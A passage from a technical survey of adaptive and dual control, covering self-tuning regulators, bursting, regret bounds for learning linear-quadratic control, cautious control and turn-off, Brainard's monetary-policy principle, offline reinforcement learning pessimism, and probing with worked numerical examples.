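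and successive outputs are uncorrelated only if d equals c or 1/c. With c between −1 and 1, the value 1/c would make the system unstable, which leaves d = c. The output is then just the newest noise, e(t+1), and no controller can remove that.

Only the ratio of the two estimates has to be right. If a = −0.9, b = 3 and c = −0.3, the best law is u = −0.2·y. A regulator that estimates a as −0.2 and b as 1 has both parameters badly wrong but still applies exactly this law.

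The argument assumes that the regulator settles down. *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (2021) cites a 1982 proof that self-tuning regulators may fail to converge. The regulator's good behaviour also depends on the cost function. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, cite results from 1985 and 1986 showing that regulators with other cost functions, such as one that penalises the input, can fail to reach the optimal control law and generally need the true parameters to reach it.

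### Persistent excitation and bursting

If a controller always applies u = (â/b̂)·y with a fixed ratio â/b̂, the input is an exact multiple of the output, and least squares cannot separate the effect of a from that of b. Åström notes that the equations for the estimates become ill-conditioned, and suggests fixing b̂ at some value. Persistent excitation requires that for every weighted combination of the measured inputs and outputs, the sum of its squares over any window of a certain length exceeds a fixed positive number. Feedback with a fixed ratio violates this condition because the combination u − (â/b̂)·y is always zero.

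For the system y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t+1) with a = b = 1, a regulator with the correct coefficients applies u = −y. Under this control the data determine only the difference a − b, so any model with equal coefficients fits them equally well, whether both are 1 or both are 0.01.

Many practical estimators also discount old data to follow a changing system. If the estimator multiplies the weight of old data by 0.99 at each step, its uncertainty about anything the new data do not reveal grows about a hundredfold in 460 steps. The estimates may then drift to 0.012 and 0.004, which are still nearly equal. The regulator now applies u = −3y, so y(t+1) = −2y(t) plus noise, and a deviation of 1 grows to 32 in five steps.

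The earlier data had fixed a − b at 0, and data from the growing oscillation show that a − 3b is −2, so a and b must both be 1. The estimates recover, the output settles, and the slow drift begins again. Control engineers call these episodes *bursting*. A long quiet record is therefore poor evidence that an adaptive controller is safe, because quiet operation lets the estimates drift.

Espana and Praly (1993) credit Anderson with tracing bursts in systems with random disturbances to signals that are not persistently exciting. His paper, *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), also suggests techniques for avoiding bursts. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) derives a lower bound on how badly a wide class of estimation algorithms can perform when excitation is insufficient and small perturbations are present. One remedy is to add variation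 to the input, but this makes regulation slightly worse at all times.

### The regret of learning linear-quadratic control

How much variation a controller should add is the question behind a series of analyses in machine learning since 2011. Their test problem is the *linear-quadratic regulator*,

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

where the learner sees the state exactly, w is random noise, the matrices A and B are unknown, and each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu with known weights Q and R. These analyses measure *regret*, which is the learner's total cost over T steps minus T times the long-run average cost of the best controller for the true system. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average cost approaches the optimum.

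Adaptive-control theorists had proved convergence of this kind decades earlier. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) credits Chen and Guo (1986) with showing that certainty-equivalent control can reach the optimal average cost if the added exploration decays at a suitable rate. In the same year, T. L. Lai showed that a self-tuning regulator with occasional added noise can keep regret growing only logarithmically when the cost is the variance of the output. These results hold as the number of steps goes to infinity, whereas the newer ones bound the regret after any finite number of steps.

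Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if the errors in A and B are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the average cost of the certainty-equivalent controller exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε². The integrator follows the same pattern, with an excess of x²·(s/m)². Dean and colleagues had designed a robust controller that explicitly allowed for model error, but their bound on its excess cost was proportional to ε, which is much larger than ε² when ε is small.

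Exploration adds less regret when the excess cost is proportional to ε², the squared estimation error, than when it is proportional to ε. If the controller adds random noise of variance σ² to its inputs for T steps, the squared error of its estimates is roughly 1/(σ²T). Acting on those estimates then adds about 1/σ² to the total cost, and the noise itself adds about σ²T. The sum is smallest when σ² is 1/√T, and regret then grows like √T. If the excess cost were proportional to ε, the same calculation would give T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, regret would be 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first observing the √T rate for this method.

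Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that for every sufficiently non-degenerate system and every algorithm, there is a nearby system on which the algorithm's expected regret is at least of order √T. The bound applies even to an exact dual controller. Planned experiments may reduce the constant or the regret in the early steps, but in general they cannot improve the rate.

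The proof uses the same gap in the data that causes bursting. Take a system with one state and one input, a = b = 1, and a cost of x² + u². The optimal law is u = −0.618x, and data collected under it show only that a − 0.618b is 0.382. A system with a = 1.062 and b = 1.1 looks identical under this law, but its own optimal law is u = −0.639x. A learner that acts almost optimally for one system cannot tell whether it is controlling the other, so it has to deviate, which raises the cost. Model errors that do show up under good control can be corrected with almost no loss of performance, because the ordinary noise w provides the variation. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm exploits this by re-estimating the model in periods of doubling length and adding a little less noise in each.

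Both analyses start from favourable conditions. Mania and colleagues assume that inputs can steer the system to any state and that the cost penalises every input. Simchowitz and Foster assume only that some feedback law stabilises the system, but they give the learner one such law to use during a burn-in period, until its estimates are reliable. Mania and colleagues also point out that guaranteeing stability requires much smaller estimation errors for the certainty-equivalent controller than for the robust one.

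### Results since 2025

*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) shows when regret can grow more slowly than √T in systems close to a known model. A learner can achieve logarithmic regret if the model errors that optimal feedback hides would not change that feedback. Otherwise, √T is the best possible rate. Liu assumes a penalty on every input, in which case logarithmic regret usually requires the data to reveal every unknown parameter.

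Vignola and colleagues removed that assumption. When the input carries no penalty, the optimal law for a one-state system is u = −(a/b)·x. Errors that cannot be detected under this feedback multiply a and b by the same factor, which leaves the law unchanged, so the learner does not need to know the two parameters separately. The self-tuning regulator benefits from the same property, and this result adds a bound for finite T. Their algorithm explores for a short initial period, whose length grows only with log T, and then acts on its estimates with no added noise. Its expected regret grows at most like log² T.

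| Analysis | Main assumptions | Growth of regret | Over a million steps, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania and colleagues | Fully controllable system, penalty on every input, small estimation errors | √T | 1,000 |
| Simchowitz and Foster | Stabilising law given at the start | √T, which no algorithm can improve in general | 1,000 |
| Vignola and colleagues | Stabilising law given, hidden errors harmless | log² T | 191 |
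| Liu | System close to a known model, hidden errors harmless | log T | 14 |

Other papers relax different assumptions. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) extends logarithmic expected regret to nonlinear systems that run in repeated episodes. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* removes the need for an initial stabilising law by first adjusting the controller directly, instead of deriving it from an estimated model.

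### Low regret and the worst step

Regret adds up excess cost over time, so it does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) makes this point and concludes that regret bounds guarantee nothing about the worst temporary deviation.

For the integrator, a regret of 1,000 over a million steps could mean an extra cost of 0.001 at every step. It could also come from a single step that leaves the state about 32 units from its target, followed by perfect control. The certainty-equivalent controller's first input, −10, has an expected excess cost of exactly 1,000. The difference between these two histories matters greatly for a machine that breaks when x passes 5, but both have the same regret.

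Longer horizons make the problem worse, because the effect of an early accident on the average approaches zero. The early period is the most dangerous, but the theory largely avoids it by assuming that the learner starts with a stabilising control law, and so already has the prior knowledge that makes its first steps tolerable. In Simchowitz and Foster's bound, the quality of that starting law affects only terms that become negligible as the horizon T grows.

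A bound that holds with 99 per cent probability does not limit the cost in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. A bound on expected regret includes those cases, so Vignola and colleagues had to control them explicitly. Their algorithm returns permanently to the stabilising law if the state grows too large or the computed gain looks implausible, but it reacts to a large state only after the state has crossed the threshold.

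To keep the state within limits throughout, a designer has to impose the limits separately. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) does this by replacing the certainty-equivalent input with a safe one whenever necessary. With high probability, these replacements add only about √T to the regret, so in this setting a safety limit need not change the rate at which regret grows.

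## Cautious control and why it can stop learning

The certainty-equivalent controller applies an input of −10 in the running example because its formula includes the estimated gain but not the uncertainty of that estimate. *Cautious control*, which minimises the expected cost of the next step, accounts for both. Klenske and Hennig trace this control law to Dreyfus in 1964.

For the integrator, with a belief of mean m and variance s², the expected value of x² after an input u is

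(x + m·u)² + s²·u² + 1

Certainty-equivalent control brings the first term to zero and accepts whatever the second, which comes from model uncertainty, then costs. Setting the derivative of the whole sum to zero instead gives the law that the exact dual controller uses at its last step:

u = −m·x / (m² + s²)

The cautious input is the certainty-equivalent input, −x/m, multiplied by m²/(m² + s²). This factor is close to 1 when the gain is well known, one half when the standard deviation equals the estimate, and close to 0 when the standard deviation is much larger than the estimate. In the running example, with x = 1, m = 0.1 and s² = 10, the factor is about 1/1,000.

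| Controller | First input | Expected x² after the step | Variance of the belief about b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 2.000 | 10.00 |
| Cautious | −0.01 | 1.999 | 9.99 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −10 | 1001 | 0.01 |

The cautious input performs best at the next step, but it improves on doing nothing by only 0.001 and gives the controller almost no new information.

The variance acts like a penalty on the input. A certainty-equivalent controller with 10u² in its cost would choose the same first input. Rathouský (2014) shows in *Active Adaptive Control* that adjusting the cost this way can reproduce cautious control for a broad class of linear models. Unlike a designer's fixed penalty, however, the variance depends on the data, so a cautious controller's past inputs determine how strongly it will act later.

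For a given s, the cautious input is largest when the estimate m equals s, where its size is |x|/(2s). With noise of variance 1, an input u adds u² to the reciprocal of the estimate's variance, so one step can increase that reciprocal by at most a fraction x²/4. When the state is 1 unit from its target, a cautious controller therefore cannot reduce the variance by more than 20 per cent in a step, however large the variance is.

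### Turn-off

Suppose the gain drifts, which adds 0.05 to the variance at every step. When s is much larger than m, one cautious step reduces the variance by about m²x². This is 0.01 in the running example, so the variance rises to 10.04 and the next input is slightly smaller. If the state and the estimate stayed the same, the variance would reach 14 after 100 steps and the input would have shrunk by almost a third. Control engineers use the term *turn-off* for this cycle, in which uncertainty about the gain keeps the inputs small and small inputs provide little information about the gain.

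Klenske and Hennig cite Aoki (1967) and Bar-Shalom (1981) for the turn-off phenomenon. Åström reports that he and Wittenmark observed it around 1970, and Wittenmark wrote a Lund research report about it, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). Hughes and Jacobs discussed it in *Turn-off, Escape and Probing in Non-linear Stochastic Control*, a paper for a 1974 symposium in Budapest.

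When the variance is finite, a controller in this condition can still start to learn, because the cautious input is proportional to x and becomes informative again once the deviation is large enough. Klenske and Hennig write that such a controller will never learn or act, even when the state is far from its target, but that is true only in the limit of very large variance. With a drift of 0.05 and an estimate of 0.1, learning outpaces the drift once the state is more than about 2.2 units from the target, and with an estimate of 0.01 the distance is about 22 units. Noise pushes an uncontrolled integrator further out over time, so the controller eventually starts to learn, but only after it has regulated badly for a while.

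If the gain is constant, nothing adds to the variance, so even small inputs slowly reduce it. Åström notes that if the cautious and certainty-equivalent controllers converge, they converge to the same control law, because the variance goes to zero. Ritschel's course recommends cautious control for systems with constant or nearly constant parameters, but not for time-varying systems in general. Turn-off usually begins when the gain or the control signal is small, and the signal is small when the controller has kept the state near its target for a long time.

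The worst case is a gain that changes sign, because it has to pass through zero. Two machines in the paper industry behave this way. One is the chip refiner that Ismail (2001) studied, which grinds wood chips into pulp between two plates. The controller sets the gap between the plates to regulate the load on the motor. When the pad of pulp between the plates begins to collapse, the effect of the gap on the load reverses, and the gap at which this happens changes unpredictably. A cautious controller would therefore make its smallest adjustments near this point, where the operator most needs to know which way to move the plates.

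The second machine is a blade coater, which spreads coating on paper. Its gain drifts as the blade wears and often switches sign. Mills switched off automatic control when the loop became unstable, so the standard controller was rarely on for more than half of a blade's life. Ismail calls turn-off a "vicious circle" and considers the cautious controller unsuitable for practical applications. This verdict fits machines like these better than processes with a steady gain. Later designers mostly kept the cautious law and added deliberate excitation.

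### When too little control is the danger

Without control, only noise moves the integrator, so acting too little lets errors build up only gradually. Rathouský analyses systems whose output grows without control. In one example, the output is multiplied by 4 at each step, and the controller estimates the gain of its input as 1 with a variance of 2. If the estimate is right, the certainty-equivalent law cancels the growth completely, but the cautious law applies only a third of that input. Each deviation is then still multiplied by about 2.7 at each step, so a deviation of 1 grows to about 19 in three steps.

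The cautious law does stabilise systems whose true gain is well above the estimate, between 2.25 and 3.75. Under the controller's own belief, it has a 16 per cent chance of stabilising the system, against 14 per cent for the certainty-equivalent law, which works for gains between 0.75 and 1.25. Caution therefore barely raises the chance of stability here, and Rathouský gives another example, with slower growth and a variance of 100, in which the cautious law is the less likely of the two to stabilise the system. Both calculations hold the control law fixed. An adaptive controller would learn quickly from a growing deviation, provided the system could withstand the deviation in the meantime.

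Rathouský's more basic objection is that cautious control, when planning over several steps, assumes that the parameters take new, independent random values at every step. This assumption keeps the calculation manageable, but most real parameters stay the same or change slowly. If the true gain is −3 today, it will be about −3 tomorrow, so errors that would average out under independent draws accumulate instead. Rathouský therefore starts from certainty-equivalent inputs when designing his own controllers.

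### Caution is not a safety limit

Cautious control makes inputs smaller because a quadratic cost penalizes large misses heavily and the controller averages over possible gains. It does not forbid any state or input. Suppose noise has moved the state to 4.9 in the running example, where the limits are −5 and 5. The cautious input is −0.05, which is expected to move the state by only 0.005. The chance of crossing the limit at the next step is 46 per cent, the same as with no input.

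A cautious input can also make a violation more likely. For example, if the controller's belief about the gain has mean 1 and variance 1 and the state is 1.8, doing nothing gives about a 1 in 1,500 chance of crossing a limit at the next step. The cautious input, −0.9, lowers the expected x² from 4.24 to 2.62 but raises the chance of crossing to about 1 in 860. A designer who tolerates at most a 1 in 1,000 chance would have to rule out this input, even though it minimizes the expected x².

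Turn-off happens because the controller looks only one step ahead and so gives no value to information, not because of the limit on its input. At the start of the running example, a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 allows inputs of up to about 0.25 in size, which is about 25 times the 0.01 that the cautious law uses.

### Brainard's principle

Economists know the cautious law as a rule for monetary policy. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, examined a policy-maker who is unsure how strongly the economy will respond to an instrument, and found that the best policy differs significantly from the best policy under certainty. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, an article from 1999, illustrates the result with a small model:

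next inflation = a·(current inflation) − b·(interest rate) + shock

Inflation and the interest rate are both deviations, with the inflation target set at zero. If a and b are known, the best interest rate is a/b times current inflation, whatever the variance of the shock. If the two coefficients are instead uncertain and independent, with means a and b, and the second has variance σ², the best rate is a·b/(b² + σ²) times current inflation, which is the cautious law again. Uncertainty about the first coefficient does not affect the best rate in this one-period problem, just as uncertainty about demand did not affect the flour shop's order.

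Suppose inflation is 2 points above target, a is 1, and the effect of the interest rate has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. The certainty-equivalent rate is 4 points. The cautious rate is 3.2, which leaves inflation 0.4 points above target on average. The policy-maker accepts this bias because a larger move would increase the variance by more than it reduced the squared bias. The Bank of England's article also reports a 1998 study by Sack, which compared such rules with American data. The optimal rule without parameter uncertainty reacted more strongly than the Federal Reserve had over the preceding decades, and allowing for the uncertainty weakened the optimal response somewhat.

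Brainard also found that a policy-maker with one target should generally use every available instrument, for the same reason that investors spread savings over several shares. If two instruments each have an average effect of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their errors are independent, using both cautiously to correct a deviation of 1 gives an expected squared miss of 0.11, compared with 0.20 for using only one.

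In the Banque de France's account of Brainard's argument, random events change how effective the instrument is at any given time, and the policy-maker already knows its average effect. Past data then cannot reveal the next random change, so acting less sacrifices no learning and there is no equivalent of turn-off. When the gain is fixed but unknown, Brainard's one-period advice leaves out the value of learning it.

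Several other considerations can reverse the advice even without any learning:

- **Covariance.** Brainard himself noted exceptions when uncertain parameters move together. If a and b each have mean 1, b has variance 0.25 and their covariance is 0.4, the best response is 12 per cent larger than the certainty-equivalent one. An economy in which inflation persists more is then probably one in which the interest rate also works better, so a strong response offsets part of the risk.
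- **Unknown persistence.** Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that uncertainty about how persistent inflation is can make a stronger response optimal, while uncertainty about other parameters weakens it. Any inflation left over today is multiplied by an unknown factor tomorrow, so removing more of it now reduces later uncertainty. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this result back to Craine in 1979.
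- **Persistent shocks.** Ferrero and colleagues (2019), whose work VoxEU's *Monetary policy in times of uncertainty* describes, found that waiting is sensible when a shock will soon fade, but that gradualism is costly for a long time when it will not.
- **Expectations.** Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) consider firms and households that know the central bank will respond weakly. They expect higher inflation and set prices accordingly, which adds to the inflation that the bank is trying to reduce. In the limiting case of their basic model, the bank ends up raising rates as much as it would have done without the caution, and inflation is further from target.
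- **Worst cases.** Giannoni (2002), as the Banque de France reports, ranked policies by their worst outcome instead of their average one and found that the aggressive ones did least badly.

Central banks have accepted some of this. Basis Point Insight's 2026 commentary *Hasn't Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* cites a 2024 speech in which Philip Jefferson, Vice Chair of the Federal Reserve, said that uncertainty justifies gradual action in some circumstances and stronger, faster action in others. The expectations argument doesn't apply to a paper mill, because it depends on people anticipating the controller, but the persistence argument does, because persistence is a milder form of the instability in Rathouský's system.

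### Expected cost under a learned model

PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011, is the reinforcement learning method closest to the cautious law. It fits a model called a *Gaussian process* to recorded transitions, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance. The variance is larger where data are scarce. PILCO then predicts a whole trajectory under a candidate policy, carrying the uncertainty forward from step to step, and adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost. It runs the new policy on the real system, adds the resulting data and repeats the process. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a cart from less than a minute of experience.

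For the integrator with a quadratic cost and a horizon of one step, this procedure gives exactly the cautious law. Over longer horizons, PILCO treats model errors at successive steps as independent, the same assumption Rathouský objects to. It does not predict how future data will change the model, so its learning is passive in the same sense.

But PILCO behaves differently because its cost rises with distance from the target and then levels off, so being very far away is hardly worse than being fairly far away. With the cost 1 − exp(−x²/2) and the usual belief about the gain, the best one-step input at x = 1 is about −0.02, close to the cautious input. At x = 5 it is about −1.5, thirty times the cautious input, because the state is already in the flat part of the cost and an unpredictable outcome can only help. Deisenroth and Rasmussen pointed out this automatic switch from exploring far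 from the target to caution near it. The switch protects PILCO from the turn-off that occurs with a quadratic cost, but it would be dangerous for a machine that breaks at x = 5.5. PILCO also collects its first data with random inputs, so it does not depend on its own cautious policy to get started.

Lukas Hewing, Juraj Kabzan and Melanie Zeilinger added explicit limits in *Cautious Model Predictive Control Using Gaussian Process Regression* (2020). *Model predictive control* plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first and then plans again. Their controller starts from an engineer's model and uses a Gaussian process to correct its errors. The predicted variance enters the expected quadratic cost, as it does in the cautious law. It also tightens the constraints where the model is less certain, so that the planned path stays farther from the limits. On miniature race cars, the controller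 improved both performance and safety over one that ignored the learned correction.

In this work, "cautious" can therefore refer to the averaged cost or to the tightened constraints, and only the constraints forbid any actions. Either can keep a controller from collecting informative data. In the running example the cost would do this, since the limit permits much larger inputs. Near a limit the constraint would do it, as when safe sets stop growing.

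### Penalising uncertainty when the data are fixed

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on recorded data without new trials. A learner that relies on a model fitted to such data tends to choose actions the data do not cover, because those are the actions whose value the model can overestimate most. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means using a low estimate of an action's value wherever the data are sparse.

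Two methods from 2020 do this with a learned model. *MOPO*, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts from each predicted reward a penalty proportional to the model's estimated error. *MOReL*, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, classifies state-action pairs as known or unknown according to how much several learned models disagree about them. In its modified model, any unknown pair leads to a halted state with a very low reward. Both groups proved that a policy's value in the altered model is, at least approximately, a lower bound on its value in reality.

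The formulas resemble the cautious law but do not match it. Adding a penalty of s²u² to the certainty-equivalent cost would give the cautious law exactly. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation that the unknown gain contributes, λ·s·|u|, shrinks more slowly as the input approaches zero. At the start of the running example, any λ above 0.063 makes the best input exactly zero. A MOReL-style rule that bans inputs with s·|u| above 0.5 still allows inputs as large as 0.16.

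| One-step rule, applied to the integrator | Input at x = 1 | Input at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent law | −10 | −50 |
| Cautious law | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Expected levelling-off cost, as in PILCO | −0.02 | −1.5 |
| Penalty on the standard deviation with λ = 1, similar to MOPO | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on poorly known inputs, similar to MOReL | −0.16 | −0.16 |

These are one-step versions for a toy system, whereas the real methods plan over many steps with neural networks. But the last two rows show that pessimism can be more or less restrictive than averaging, depending on how the designer formulates it. The penalised learner would stay at zero forever if it had to collect its own data. The learner with the ban would increase the reciprocal of its variance by 25 per cent at each step, and the ban would permit larger inputs as the variance fell.

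Turn-off cannot occur with a fixed dataset, because the policy does not influence what the learner sees. Refusing to act on sparse data therefore loses no information, as in Brainard's problem. The difficulty appears when engineers later let the trained policy gather new data. Ashvin Nair and colleagues found in *AWAC* (2020) that several methods built to keep a policy close to its recorded data improved little in this phase. Those methods restricted the policy directly instead of penalising model uncertainty, but the result was similar, because a rule that was sensible without new data held back learning once new data became available.

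## Probing and the value of information

A cautious controller can stop learning because it optimizes only the next step. A controller that looks further ahead may benefit from probing, but it must estimate the value of a measurement before making it.

### Pricing a measurement in advance

Statisticians call the calculation *preposterior analysis*. For each reading the measurement might give, the controller works out its updated belief, the action it would then take and the resulting cost. It averages these costs, weighting each by the probability of its reading under the present belief. The value of the measurement is the expected cost without it, minus this average.

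No measurement of the gain can be worth more than learning the gain exactly. In the running example, doing nothing for n steps has a cost of n + n(n + 1)/2, while a controller that knows the gain has a cost of n. Exact knowledge is therefore worth n(n + 1)/2, which is 3 for two steps and 210 for twenty.

Suppose the controller probes with an input of −1. The expected x² is 11.8 after the first step and, if the controller then applies the cautious law with its new estimate, about 2.1 after the second. With no input, the expected x² is 2 and then 3, so the two-step total is about 13.9 with the probe and 5 without it. Over twenty steps the total with no input is 230, which leaves far more room to recover the 9.8 that the probe adds at the first step.

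How soon the probe becomes worthwhile depends on how well the controller performs from the third step on. At best, it controls perfectly, and its only loss comes from the noise. At worst, it applies no further input, so it makes no use of what the probe revealed and the noise accumulates again.

| Steps | No input at all | Probe, one correction, then perfect control | Probe, one correction, then no input | Known gain |
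|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 16.9 | 26.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 65 | 21.9 | 66.4 | 10 |
| 20 | 230 | 31.9 | 222 | 20 |

If control is perfect afterwards, the probe's benefit outweighs its initial loss within five steps. Even with the wasteful controller, it does so after twelve. Smaller probes make up their loss sooner, which is why the best first input for a two-step problem has a size of about 0.14 rather than zero.

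### Three parts of the expected cost

For larger problems, we cannot average over every possible reading at every future step. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) approximates the average in a way that shows where the cost comes from. For each input under consideration, the controller predicts the next state and plans the remaining steps as a certainty-equivalent controller would. It then treats noise and parameter errors as small deviations from this planned path and adds up the costs they would cause, which gives a total with three terms.

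The deterministic term is the cost of the input plus the cost of the planned path, calculated as if the estimates were exact and there were no noise. The certainty-equivalent input minimizes this term.

The caution term covers the controller's current uncertainty and future noise, which the input cannot reduce. The input still affects how much this uncertainty matters because it multiplies any error in the estimated gain. In the integrator, the term therefore contains s²u².

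The probing term covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions. It is a sum of future variances, each multiplied by a weight for how much those decisions depend on the unknown quantity. For a single unknown gain and two steps it is

½ · w · s²Q / (s²u² + Q)

where Q is the variance of the noise, w is the weight, and the fraction is the variance of the gain estimate after one observation. A larger input shrinks this fraction. The weight is never negative, so learning can only lower the term. Bar-Shalom and Tse treat w as the approximate value of future information.

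Their first test problem, Case I, is the system

x(k+1) = 0.7·x(k) + b·u(k) + 3.5 + e(k)

which starts at 0 and has noise of variance 0.2. The belief about b has mean −0.5 and variance 0.5. The controller chooses two inputs, and the cost is half the sum of the squares of both inputs and both resulting states. Because the constant 3.5 pushes the state away from its target at every step, any sensible controller has to act even if it places no value on learning. The formulas give these values for the first input:

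| First input | Deterministic | Caution | Probing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.29 | −0.89 | 2.55 | 21.94 |
| 1.33 | 16.94 | 1.53 | 0.40 | 18.86 |
| 2.53 | 15.96 | 4.52 | 0.11 | 20.58 |

The total is smallest at an input of 1.33, below the certainty-equivalent input of 2.53. Raising the input from 1.33 to 2.53 lowers the deterministic term by 0.98 and the probing term by 0.29 but adds 2.99 to the caution term, so caution dominates in this problem.

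The caution term can be negative because it is calculated as if the controller will know the gain before choosing its second input. A spread of possible gains then helps slightly, since a strong gain lets the controller make the correction with a smaller input. The probing term adds back what the controller loses by not knowing the gain.

### The 1976 experiment

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested their controller on seven versions of this two-step problem. In each simulated run they drew a true gain from the prior and a random noise term, computed the next state, updated the belief and applied the best last input. They averaged 10,000 runs for each first input, using the same random numbers every time so that different draws would not distort the comparison. They then searched over first inputs to find the best one.

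They compared five ways of choosing the first input. Three were certainty equivalence, their own method, and a cautious planner that accounts for present uncertainty over both steps but ignores what it will learn. The other two, by the economists Elizabeth MacRae and Gregory Chow, use different approximations to anticipate learning.

| Case | What changes | Certainty equivalence | Cautious planner | MacRae | Chow | Bar-Shalom and Tse | Optimum |
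|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Problem described above | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.25 | 17.40 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| II | Case I with cheaper inputs | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.53 | 13.10 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| III | Case II with more noise | 18.47 | 14.55 | 14.63 | 14.55 | 15.07 | 14.54 |
| IV | Case II with a mean gain of 0 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | Case II with a weaker push and more noise | 2.11 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.92 | 1.93 | 1.88 |
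| VI | Case V with less carried over between steps | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| VII | Case VI with less noise and no cost on the first state | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In Case I the optimal first input was 1.63. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller chose 1.33, which was a little too cautious. The simple cautious planner chose 1.71 and came within 0.01 of the optimal cost.

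Probing matters most in Case IV, where the mean gain is 0 and the controller has no basis for choosing a direction. Four of the methods chose a first input of exactly zero and learned nothing. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller chose 2.40, which was more than the optimal 1.67 but still cut the cost by 22 per cent. In the other cases the constant term made every controller act, so each learned something about the gain. Tse's earlier paper (1974), also called *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, describes this learning as "accidental" rather than deliberate.

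No method was best in every case. Bar-Shalom and Tse's was best only in Case IV and worst in Case VII, behind even certainty equivalence. Case VII shows a weakness in their approximation. The first state is not penalized and has little effect on the next, so probing adds little to the total cost. The optimal input was 0.85, but certainty equivalence chose 0.34 and their controller chose only 0.08. They attributed the cautious planner's good results to the short horizon and accidental learning, and wanted tests over longer horizons.

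Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, used a simplified version of their method to calculate first inputs for the system of Case I over longer horizons. The input rose from 1.75 for two steps to 2.52 for four, 2.92 for eight and 3.10 for sixteen. Part of this increase is unrelated to information. Since 70 per cent of each deviation carries over to the next step, early corrections prevent more later deviation when more steps remain, and the certainty-equivalent input also rises, from 2.53 to about 3.9. But Norman's input grows faster, from 69 to 79 per cent of the certainty-equivalent one. Caution therefore still outweighs probing at sixteen steps, though by less than at two.

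### Which problems reward probing

An engineer can judge from the size of the three terms whether a dual controller is worth the trouble. *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985), a report that reprints a 1981 article, classifies problems by their dominant term.

Probing dominates in the interception example. The controller has twenty steps to bring one of three state variables to a target value, and six of the system's parameters are poorly known. The cost depends only on the final position and a small penalty on the inputs, so the controller can experiment freely on the way. The probing term made up about 80 per cent of the expected cost. In 20 simulated runs, the dual controller improved on certainty equivalence by about 85 per cent.

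Bar-Shalom's other two examples are models of the US economy, with government spending as the input and a horizon of seven quarters. One model has three state variables and five uncertain parameters, and its caution term dominates. The other has eleven state variables and three uncertain parameters, and its deterministic term dominates, so certainty equivalence is good enough. Economists fitted both models to the same data, so the case for experimenting on an economy can depend on which model they choose.

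Bar-Shalom used this classification to answer Wonham's argument that subtler control logic adds little. The argument holds when the deterministic term or the caution term dominates, but fails when the initial uncertainty is large and the controller can remove it in time to benefit.

Whether probing is worthwhile also depends on the weight given to the final state. In a two-step problem with an unknown gain, Bar-Shalom found two separate best inputs, one on either side of zero, when that weight was 10. When it was 1, there was only one, close to the certainty-equivalent input, because final accuracy no longer justified an experiment. Lower noise made the two minima sharper and the penalty for choosing zero much higher, because each measurement then gave more information.

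Norman varied the stakes by changing the final target. The controllers had to keep the state near zero for nine steps and reach the target on the tenth. With a target of 0, the cautious planner had an average cost of 9.67 over 100 runs and the dual controller 10.49, so probing slightly hurt performance. With a target of 1,000, the dual controller's cost was 5,963, compared with 83,697 for the cautious planner and 161,511 for certainty equivalence. A controller that knew the parameters had a cost of 4,947.

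### Probing too much

Norman also found a problem on which the dual controller did worse than the cautious planner, with an average cost of 20.5 against 15.9 over three sets of runs. The true gain was 1, but in many runs the few earlier observations gave an estimate close to zero. In one such run the estimate was 0.157, which implied that a large input would hardly move the state, so the dual controller applied −8.1 as a probe. The state went to −8.4, and the controller had to use the next step to correct it. Its total cost in that run was 47.7, compared with 12.4 for the cautious planner, which had started with an input of about −1.

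Underestimating the gain is the most worrying safety error a probing controller can make, because it makes a probe look more necessary and less disruptive than it is.

Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximation has the same weakness in the running example. It evaluates the remaining uncertainty as if the controller would apply a certainty-equivalent input at the second step, which would be close to −10 because the estimated gain is only 0.1. This greatly overstates the harm from an error in the gain, because the controller would actually act cautiously at that step. Over two steps, the formulas give a first input of about −1.7, twelve times the size of the exact answer, and this raises the expected x² after the first step from 2 to about 31.

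### Bonuses, Thompson sampling and random noise

Most reinforcement learning methods use simpler rules to explore instead of calculating what information is worth. Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies*, call these strategies "somewhat ad hoc" and present dual control as the formal answer to how much exploration a task needs.

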